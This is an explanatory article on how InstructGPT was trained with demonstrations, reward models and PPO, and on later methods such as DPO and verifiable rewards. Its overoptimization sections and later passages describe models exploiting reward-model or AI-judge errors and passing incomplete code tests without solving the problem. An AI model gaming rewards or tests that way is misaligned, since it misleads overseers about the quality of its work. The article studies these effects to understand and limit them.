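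These results support the worry about relying on 40 people, but they don't measure how much that reliance harmed InstructGPT. PRISM's participants were deliberately discussing contentious subjects, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted ordinary writing help. PRISM was also limited, since everyone spoke English and the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

### Asking more people

A larger group of raters helps only if the answers they see differ in ways they care about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts, including some the researchers had selected to express different values. Some answers were more religious or traditional and others more secular,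 and another set contrasted personal autonomy with economic and physical security.

People within each country varied widely, but the English answers of the 21 models in the study almost always leaned secular and toward autonomy, a range that covered only 41 percent of the participants' preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional answer. If all four candidates are secular, someone who is grieving and wants a reply that draws on their faith can't express that preference.

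OpenAI's labelers were similarly restricted, because they could rank only what its models produced. Hiring a more varied team wouldn't have fixed this by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 percent. They used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries.

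Synthetic data is a cheaper way to cover more countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preference examples representing 20 countries. Training on them reduced the error in matching a country's values by up to 27.7 percent compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found the resulting answers more representative of their national values. But the people surveyed only answered questions about their values and never ranked the AI answers in the dataset, so a model inferred their preferences between those answers.

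Despite such projects, many preference judgments still come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the company that builds the model, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Replacing these annotators with AI judges gives more influence to whoever writes the judges' instructions.

Demographic variety may matter less for some judgments than for others. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people chose the preferable action in each scenario, giving about 23,000 judgments. People in the different demographic groups recorded were similarly likely to choose actions that showed a particular psychological trait. The researchers still recommended a larger and more international sample, and individuals can disagree a lot even when group averages are similar.

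Companies have also asked the public about the written principles behind a model's behavior. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early attempt to gather preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, and train a language model to follow principles based on them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method, used for the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ, and ranked four answers to each prompt. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

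The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to draft possible changes to the Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some and deferred or rejected others.

The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it may seem. Participants didn't read the document, and the model that applied it had already been trained on human preferences, which could have brought its rankings closer to theirs. OpenAI used participants' input as evidence but made the decision itself, and it didn't go back to ask whether they approved of the final proposals. All participants also had to read English. OpenAI reported that in its earlier grant program for public input, some teams found that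 people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams struggled to reach people with little internet access. The company describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

A ranking doesn't record why someone preferred an answer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) looks for those reasons in criteria that participants in OpenAI's study rated or wrote themselves. The dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and they can reveal conflicts that a single ranking would hide. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context.

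In a follow-up with 982 people, answers that scored higher on these criteria won a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. The scores matched the order of the crowd's combined ranking about 75 percent of the time. Averaging removes some of the disagreement between people, which would explain why the second number is higher. A method that works well for a crowd can therefore still be a poor guide to what one member wants.

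### Feedback from the users themselves

Users often reveal what they wanted in their next message, when they correct the model or rephrase the request. OpenAI's labelers compared answers without seeing these replies. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much this information adds. They collected complaints and corrections from real conversations and had two models revise the original answers, with and without the user's feedback.

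The larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with feedback and 70 percent without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53 percent of cases with feedback and 26 percent without it. Without feedback, a model asked to improve an answer often can't find what bothered the user.

The researchers then had a stronger model judge the two revisions without seeing the feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and so should have won, the judge preferred it just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one.

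These last figures are shaky because another automated judge decided whether a problem had been fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore also planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. Agreement with human checks rose to 0.81, but the judge preferred the correct revision in only 54.6 percent of the decisive cases for the larger model, compared with 80.9 percent for the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested automated judges, so human labelers might do better or worse.

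Before running the test on real conversations, the researchers removed about half of the feedback because it wouldn't apply to everyone who made the same request. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. Leaving out such feedback makes sense when training a model for the general public, but this user had wanted a vegan recipe all along. A labeler who saw only the request for pasta could have ranked a recipe with bacon highest.

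## How demonstrations and rankings became a trained model

Labelers wrote the prompt asking for a sentence containing "serendipity", to which GPT-3 responded with three more definitions. OpenAI used three steps to teach GPT-3 to write the sentence. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labelers had written. OpenAI then used the labelers' rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how much labelers would like it. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned GPT-3 so that its answers scored higher. The serendipity prompt can illustrate all three steps, but the actual reinforcement learning used only prompts from customers.

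### Imitating written answers

The labeler's answer to the serendipity prompt was a single sentence about running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom. SFT puts the prompt and this answer together as one text and does the same calculation as pretraining, but only on the answer. With x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, training lowers

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

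A token to which the model assigned a 50 percent probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 1 percent adds 4.6. The largest corrections therefore come where the labeler wrote something the model had rated improbable. In all 12,725 training examples, an answer follows the instruction, so training makes the model more likely to follow an instruction with an answer.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the full set of demonstrations 16 times. Labelers preferred its answers with more training, and the reward model scored them higher. But after a single pass, the model was getting worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't trained on. That is normally a sign that a model is memorizing its examples and that training should stop.

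A likely reason is that this loss measures how likely the model was to write the labeler's exact words. Suppose a model answering the serendipity prompt gives a high probability to a sentence about finding a lost ring while gardening. If the labeler wrote about Margaret instead, the loss will be high, even though the model's sentence could still be good. The reward model's score predicted human preferences better than the loss did, so the researchers used the score to choose the final SFT model.

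The three steps did not run strictly in order. The reward model was trained mostly on rankings of answers from SFT models, with some from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. It then helped to select an SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues described the ranking and reinforcement learning steps as a cycle that developers can repeat.

A demonstration shows the model one acceptable answer, but not which other answers would be nearly as good and which would be useless. More passes over the same demonstrations don't add that information. Rankings supply some of it, and for many tasks people can compare answers faster than they can write them.

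### Turning rankings into a score

The reward model is a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters and a different last layer. Instead of a probability for every possible next token, it outputs one number for a prompt and a complete answer. Suppose a labeler ranks four answers to the serendipity prompt, and the reward model, partway through its training, gives them these invented scores:

| Rank | Answer | Score |
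|---|---|---|
| 1 | One sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom | 1.0 |
| 2 | The definition again, then a long sentence about Lori, who finds a marketing job by luck | 0.0 |
| 3 | "Serendipity is a nice word." | −0.5 |
| 4 | Three new definitions | −2.5 |

Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 ranking prompts therefore produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. For each pair, training lowers

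loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) × E[log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))]

θ is the reward model's parameters, r(x, w) is its score for the answer the labeler preferred, and r(x, l) is its score for the other answer. E is an average over the comparisons in the dataset. C(K, 2) is the number of pairs in a ranking of K answers, and dividing by it keeps prompts with nine answers from counting far more than prompts with four. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability.

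When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50 percent chance that a labeler prefers each one. The first two answers in the table are 1 point apart, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler would choose the sentence about Margaret 73 percent of the time. For the first and last answers, which are 3.5 points apart, it predicts 97 percent. If a labeler chooses the sentence about Margaret over the one about Lori, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the labeler chooses the one about Lori, the pair adds 1.31, and training changes the two scores much more.

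This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change its result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

At first, the researchers treated each pair of answers as a separate training example. With nine answers to a prompt, every answer appears in eight pairs, and the reward model overfit within a single pass through the data. The researchers fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together, which also took less computation because the model had to process each answer only once. They still stopped after one pass, because further passes quickly made the model's predictions on new comparisons worse.

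OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train every size of InstructGPT, including the 175-billion-parameter version. A larger reward model might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable, and the next step would have needed much more computing power with it.

To test how well a reward model predicts the choices of labelers it wasn't trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4 percent of new choices by labelers in their training groups and 69.6 percent of choices by the group left out. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. They were still wrong more than a quarter of the time, and the final step trained InstructGPT to get the highest possible score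 from a reward model.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

The reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), works by trial and error. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, sampling each token from its own probabilities. The reward model then scores the answer, and the episode ends without a reply from the user.

Another model, the value function, estimates the score to expect. Suppose its estimate for the serendipity prompt is 0.2. If the language model writes the sentence about Margaret and receives 1.0, PPO raises the probability of the tokens in that sentence because the score is higher than estimated. If it writes three definitions and receives −2.5, PPO lowers the probability of those tokens. PPO also limits each update so that a batch of lucky answers can't change the model too much. At InstructGPT's setting, moving a token's probability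 more than 20 percent from its value when the model wrote the answer brings no further gain in the training objective.

Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 of these episodes in batches of 512. With about 31,000 prompts, each prompt came up roughly eight times. The full quantity that training raises is

objective(φ) = E[r(x, y) − β log(P_RL(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log P_RL(z)]

where

- φ stands for the parameters of the model in training;
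- x is a customer's prompt and y is the answer the model has just written;
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score, whose parameters no longer change;
- P_RL is the probability according to the model in training, and P_SFT is the probability according to the supervised model it started from;
- β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and is 0.02;
- z is a passage from GPT-3's original pretraining data;
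- γ sets the strength of the pretraining term, and is 27.8.

The middle part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It lowers the reward for answers that have become much more likely than they were after supervised fine-tuning. Without it, the model could drift toward strange answers that the reward model overrates.

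Suppose the sentence about Margaret has 20 tokens, and training has made each of them twice as likely. The whole sentence is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.9, and multiplying by 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.28, so the sentence's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.72. The penalty is small for so large a change because the logarithm grows slowly. But it adds up over tokens, so a 200-token answer with the same shift in every token would lose 2.8 points, compared with a gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst answers in the table.

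Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with a β of 2. The best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. With a β of 2, the sentence about Margaret would lose 28 points, so training would barely change the model.

The last part of the objective continues the original pretraining, without prompts or rewards, on eight random passages for every episode, so that the model stays good at predicting ordinary text. The study calls models trained without this part (γ set to zero) PPO, and models trained with the full objective PPO-ptx. It usually uses "InstructGPT" to mean the PPO-ptx models.

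Reinforcement learning started from a separate SFT model trained for two passes over the demonstrations, with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in. This is the SFT model in the formula, whereas the one in the study's comparisons was trained for 16 passes. The researchers found that the exact choice of starting model made little difference.

### What the training cost

The pretraining term is there because PPO alone damaged abilities that GPT-3 already had. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an "alignment tax" and worried that a large decline would give developers a reason to prefer more capable but less aligned models.

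These are the scores of the models with 175 billion parameters, with only an instruction and with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, instruction only | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, instruction only | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, instruction only | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
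| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

SQuADv2 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP contains questions that require comparing or combining numbers in a passage, such as which age group was the second largest. The scores for both measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a reference translation.

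When the prompt contained only an instruction, the pretraining term restored about four fifths of the performance PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and two thirds of what it had lost in translation, but only about a seventh on DROP. When the prompt included worked examples, PPO-ptx came within 2 points of GPT-3 on DROP and matched it on SQuADv2, but remained 3 points behind in translation. It beat GPT-3 by 80.7 percent to 78.1 on HellaSwag, which tests picking a plausible continuation.

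Part of the DROP result may reflect style rather than lost ability. The SFT model, trained without reinforcement learning, also scored only 15.8 with an instruction alone, but with examples it scored 35.9, slightly more than GPT-3. DROP's answers are short, such as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to answer people more fully would lose points for every extra word until examples showed it the expected format. Style can't explain everything, because PPO without the pretraining term stayed well below GPT-3 on all three tests even with examples.

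The tax also didn't apply to every task. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 got 56.3 percent right with only an instruction, while the PPO model got 70.4 percent.

Strengthening the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler repair that also holds the model near its starting point, didn't restore the smallest model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues measured the penalty for this 1.3-billion-parameter model against the original GPT-3 and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, which sharply reduced the model's reward. A pretraining coefficient of 20 or more reversed the drops in score at that size with little reduction in reward.

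The difference makes sense because the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts. It can limit how much those answers change without preserving how the model handles a passage from an encyclopedia. The pretraining term trains on that kind of text directly. But adding this term roughly doubled the training time, and when the researchers trained the small model for twice as many episodes, its scores on both reading tests fell slightly below GPT-3's.

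This training still took little compute compared with pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a quadrillion calculations per second kept up for a day. At the same model size, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning with PPO-ptx took 60. Together, these were 1.8 percent of the pretraining figure, and Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that alignment requires few resources. The total excludes the labelers' work and the experiments that came before the final runs.

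### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model only approximates people's judgments, and optimizing hard against it exploits its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in the InstructGPT setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the labelers. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and tracked its scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

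The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Someone looking only at the smaller model's score would have thought the training was succeeding throughout.

The result followed a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the one it started from, the gold score R under reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

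where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). A similar formula holds for best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers from it, and keeps the one with the highest score:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the second formula gives a gold score that is 0.75 at a distance of 1, reaches its maximum of 1 at a distance of 2, and falls back to zero at a distance of 4, losing all the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

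Random error in the scores explains part of this, because choosing the highest-scoring answers favors those whose errors raised their scores. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, and that both vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, because error accounts for the other point. With random error alone, true quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. True quality fell instead, so Gao and colleagues concluded that some other kind of error must also be involved. One possibility is that optimization reaches answers unlike any the reward model learned to judge.

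Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimization than smaller ones, but didn't overoptimize more.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty was less useful than its role in InstructGPT would suggest. It acted like stopping training early, since the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. This is compatible with the low ratings labelers gave to InstructGPT models trained without a penalty. Over a fixed number of episodes, a model with no penalty can move past the point where the gold score peaks, and either a penalty or an earlier stop would prevent that. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

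The experiment shows how well smaller models can approximate InstructGPT's reward model, but it doesn't test how well that reward model approximates people's judgments. The reward model, which served as the judge, was also perfectly consistent, whereas labelers disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, so overoptimization could well begin sooner with real feedback. Raters also share weaknesses, such as a preference for answers that agree with them. A reward model can learn these accurately, and they wouldn't appear as errors.

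*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) connects the amount of data to the amount of optimization it can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of up to K, the best achievable performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

More optimization helps only until K reaches about log M. After that, the developer needs many more comparisons. Squaring their number, from a thousand to a million, doubles log M and would raise the ceiling by about 41 percent. The formula fit experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model judged the answers and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its judgments.

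### Fewer kinds of answers

There are countless good sentences containing "serendipity", and a model trained this way may end up writing nearly the same one every time. The objective itself pushes in this direction. Leaving out the pretraining term, the model that would maximize it gives each answer the probability

P(y | x) ∝ P_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write about Margaret or about a lost ring, and the reward model scores the sentence about Margaret 0.1 higher. That difference predicts that labelers would prefer it 52.5 percent of the time. But with a β of 0.02, the exponent is 5, and the fully optimized model writes about Margaret 148 times for each time it writes about the ring. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about synonyms: a person may hardly care which of two words is used, but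 the optimal model nearly always picks the same one. Likewise, when a narrow majority of labelers prefers one answer, the optimal model gives that answer almost every time. InstructGPT's training stopped after a fixed number of episodes, so it may not have reached this extreme.

Experiments confirm the tendency. For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and generated 16 summaries of each post. The summaries from the model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were much more alike than those from the SFT model. On some measures, even its summaries of different posts were more alike. But GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated the RLHF model's summaries better than the SFT model's, and the gap was wider on material unlike the training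 data, such as news articles.

Reinforcement learning does not explain all of this. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. They had each copy answer the same prompts 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

The Think version, which learns to reason at length before answering, lost 62 percent of its original diversity in supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages hardly changed this. The Instruct version, trained on more varied demonstrations, lost 38 percent in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 percent of the original when it learned from preferences. Both ended with little more than a third of their original diversity. A third version skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference learning and was trained only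 with reinforcement learning. It kept 93 percent, although its rewards came from checks on the answers rather than from human preferences.

Think's demonstrations all came from two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues believe the uniformity of those demonstrations probably narrowed Think's answers. By that reasoning, 40 labelers following shared instructions could also have narrowed InstructGPT's answers before any ranking took place.

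Some loss of variety is desirable, because a model that stops making arithmetic mistakes gives fewer different answers. To separate this effect from other lost variety, Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. After they excluded the wrong answers, only 38 percent of the reduction remained in one set of programming problems, but 83 percent remained in a test of following precise instructions.

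The trade-off is clearest in fiction. Another model rated the trained versions' stories above the original model's more than 97 percent of the time. But 16 stories from the original model fell into about seven distinct kinds, while 16 from a trained model fell into fewer than three. Training therefore improves a single story, but someone who asks for ten ideas gets much the same idea several times.

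*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the human writing they should match, and that further supervised fine-tuning can bring a model's diversity closer to the target, whether it starts too high or too low.

### Which models on the API used PPO

Much of the early discussion of lost diversity concerned text-davinci-002, a model that had not been trained with PPO. OpenAI's customers knew the InstructGPT models as text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and many people assumed that OpenAI had trained them as the paper described. One essay about text-davinci-002's repetitive answers even had RLHF in its title. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by the same writer on the forum LessWrong, corrected the mistake and apologized for spreading it. The only public hint had been a footnote in OpenAI's announcement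 that mentioned a slightly different training method.

OpenAI later published an index of its models that settled the question:

| API model | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations and on model answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning with PPO against a reward model |

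OpenAI called the method for the earlier models FeedME. For the serendipity prompt, labelers would rate several answers, and any that earned a 7 would become training examples. The rest would be discarded, so the model would learn nothing from how bad the three definitions were. The method needs no reward model, value function or KL penalty.

FeedME could still pass on some effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Jan Leike said the highly rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models". That mix could have included models trained with PPO, in which case text-davinci-002 might have picked up their behavior. The published information doesn't settle this, and the API models could also differ in their pretraining data, so comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of PPO. Results from using "InstructGPT" through the API in early 2022 are also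 not direct evidence about the PPO models in the paper.

### What replaced these parts

Developers still train language models first on demonstrations and then on some form of feedback, but the sources of both and the way models learn from them have changed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the fully optimized model. Solving that formula for the reward gives

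r(x, y) = β log(P(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. A language model therefore implies a reward for every answer, based on how much likelier the answer has become since supervised fine-tuning. DPO puts this implied reward into the loss for the reward model. The two c(x) terms cancel because both answers belong to the same prompt, which leaves

loss = −log σ(β log(P(w | x) / P_SFT(w | x)) − β log(P(l | x) / P_SFT(l | x)))

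Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the sentence about Margaret four times as likely and the three definitions a quarter as likely. The implied gap is 0.1 × log 16, or about 0.28, which corresponds to the sentence being preferred 57 percent of the time. If labelers prefer it more often than that, training pushes the probabilities further apart. The developer needs only pairs of answers and ordinary gradient updates, and the model doesn't have to write anything during training.

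Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods. Correcting for the methods' tendency to produce longer answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

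DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers. For this reason, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, keeps reinforcement learning against a reward model. It uses a public reward model with 8 billion parameters rather than collecting new human judgments, and it subtracts points for length. The developers tracked a held-out score during training and released the model from the 29th iteration.

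Other models now supply much of the feedback that labelers once gave. Like InstructGPT's reward model, an AI judge stands in for people. It can choose between two answers, or check an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. For the serendipity prompt, a rubric might require a single sentence that contains the word and shows what it means. *PaperGym* (2026) points out that rubrics are easier to interpret than one overall score, but judging every answer takes many calls to a model, and the model in training can learn to exploit whatever the judge overlooks.

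Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, is a bigger departure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training methods, gives as examples a math answer that matches the known solution, code that passes its tests, and an agent that finds the right fact. PaperGym calls this method the dominant approach for training models to reason.

A common algorithm for it, GRPO, also doesn't use PPO's value function, because it compares answers to the same problem with one another. If a model makes eight attempts at a math problem and two are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

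Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines several of these changes. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), documents supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in turn. With the data sizes that Karouzos and colleagues give for the 7-billion-parameter Think version, the stages compare with InstructGPT's as follows:

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Think (2025) |
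|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 13,000, written by labelers | About 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, written by two other models |
| Preferences | Labelers' rankings for 33,000 prompts, used to train a reward model | About 200,000 pairs, used directly in DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts, scored by the reward model, with PPO and a KL penalty | About 105,000 prompts, with verifiable rewards, a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty |

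InstructGPT used the KL penalty mainly to keep the model from exploiting errors in a learned score. Dropping the penalty is less risky when the score comes from a program that compares two numbers, because the program has fewer errors to exploit. Tests for code can still be incomplete, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

Verifiable rewards also have a weakness, since a long attempt gets only one score, at the end. On-policy distillation gives more detailed guidance. The model in training writes an answer, and a stronger model provides its own probabilities for every token. In *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe both methods as widely adopted. They note that distillation doesn't account for whether the final answer is correct and limits the model in training to the stronger model's level. They got better results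 on six reasoning tests by combining the two methods.

The older methods remain in use alongside these. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November report on a small model, describes a round of DPO after distillation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), from October, describes supervised fine-tuning on human and synthetic data, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning includes RLHF and draws on reward models, automatic checks and task success. A program can confirm that a response to the serendipity prompt is one sentence long and contains the word, but judging whether the sentence is good still takes a person or a model trained to imitate human judgments.

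## How much people preferred InstructGPT, and what that measures

In OpenAI's main test, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85 percent of the time. Several checks suggest that this lead didn't depend on the particular prompts or labelers. But people can prefer an answer for its length, layout or confident tone as well as for its usefulness, and a win rate doesn't separate these reasons.

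### The main comparison

The test prompts came from customers who had no prompts in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues measured each model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its answer to that of a fixed baseline. They chose the 175-billion-parameter supervised model as the baseline because its performance fell near the middle of the group. For the largest InstructGPT, they reported these results against models of the same size, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

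| Opponent | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| The supervised model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of academic tasks | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79 ± 4% |

The researchers held a contest to write the few-shot prompt and picked the entry that earned GPT-3 the highest scores from the reward model.

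The labelers' 1-to-7 ratings largely agreed with their rankings, and their yes-or-no answers help explain their preferences. Compared with GPT-3, the InstructGPT models more often attempted the right task, kept to explicit limits such as "2 paragraphs or less", and wrote responses suitable for a customer assistant. The researchers pooled models of different sizes for these results because they had limited data. Labelers can check a paragraph limit whatever style they prefer, so at least part of InstructGPT's lead came from doing what the prompt asked.

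Labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to Ouyang and colleagues, they did so even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. But the small model was not more capable in general. When given only an instruction, it scored 55 percent on HellaSwag, which tests plausible continuations, while the large GPT-3 scored 78. It also scored lower on answering questions about passages (45 to 64) and translating from French (26 to 39). Labelers most likely preferred it because it usually attempted the task. For someone who wants a story about a frog, even a clumsy story is more useful than three well-written assignments.

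The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, putting more money into alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models.

### What each step of training added

Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least. They liked it considerably more with a good prompt, more again after it was trained on demonstrations, and still more after reinforcement learning. OpenAI also mixed in pretraining text to protect the model's other abilities, but this made little difference to labelers' preferences.

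The order of these steps is clearer than their sizes. Prompted GPT-3 scored below the supervised model on the common scale, but InstructGPT was preferred to both at similar rates, 71 percent of the time over prompted GPT-3 and 73.4 percent over the supervised model.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes an independent attempt at the same training sequence, starting from the pretrained model LLaMA. Human judges preferred LLaMA to a fixed reference model 7 percent of the time. Its win rate rose to 44 percent after training on demonstrations, and to 55 percent after PPO with human feedback. Both steps helped, as they had at OpenAI, but the demonstrations accounted for 37 of the 48 percentage points gained.

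AlpacaFarm also tested simpler ways of using preferences. Drawing several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one worked better than every other method except PPO. A simplified version of FeedME, the method behind text-davinci-002, did no better than training on demonstrations alone. AlpacaFarm also found that answers often became longer after PPO.

### Testing other prompts and other labelers

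Customers wrote the test prompts for early versions of InstructGPT, so most were plain instructions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, written in the style that worked for that model. The larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on these prompts, but the results hardly changed, so prompt style alone does not explain why GPT-3 lost.

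Another worry was that InstructGPT had learned the tastes of the particular labelers who trained it. But a second group of labelers, whom OpenAI hadn't screened and who took no part in the training, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. So the preference didn't depend on the original labelers or on how OpenAI selected them. Both groups came from Upwork and Scale AI, though, so they may have had much in common that a random group of customers would not.

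The reward models provide similar evidence. Their accuracy at predicting labelers' preferences fell only from 72.4 to 69.6 percent on labelers whose judgments they hadn't trained on, and it would have fallen much further if they had mostly learned individual quirks. But all these labelers belonged to one team and had the same instructions, so the small drop doesn't rule out habits that the whole team shared.

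OpenAI said it still needed to study broader groups of users, as well as prompts on which people disagree about what the model should do. It never asked the customers who wrote the prompts which answers they preferred.

### Comparison with models trained on academic tasks

Before InstructGPT, other researchers had added written instructions to public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, then fine-tuned models on the result. OpenAI fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each of two such collections, FLAN and T0, to compare them with its own data.

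The FLAN collection had 1.2 million examples and T0 had 96 million, so the researchers sampled about a million from T0. They kept the version of each model that the reward model scored highest. Both versions had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of demonstrations used to train the supervised model. More training would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's score had leveled off after 400,000 examples.

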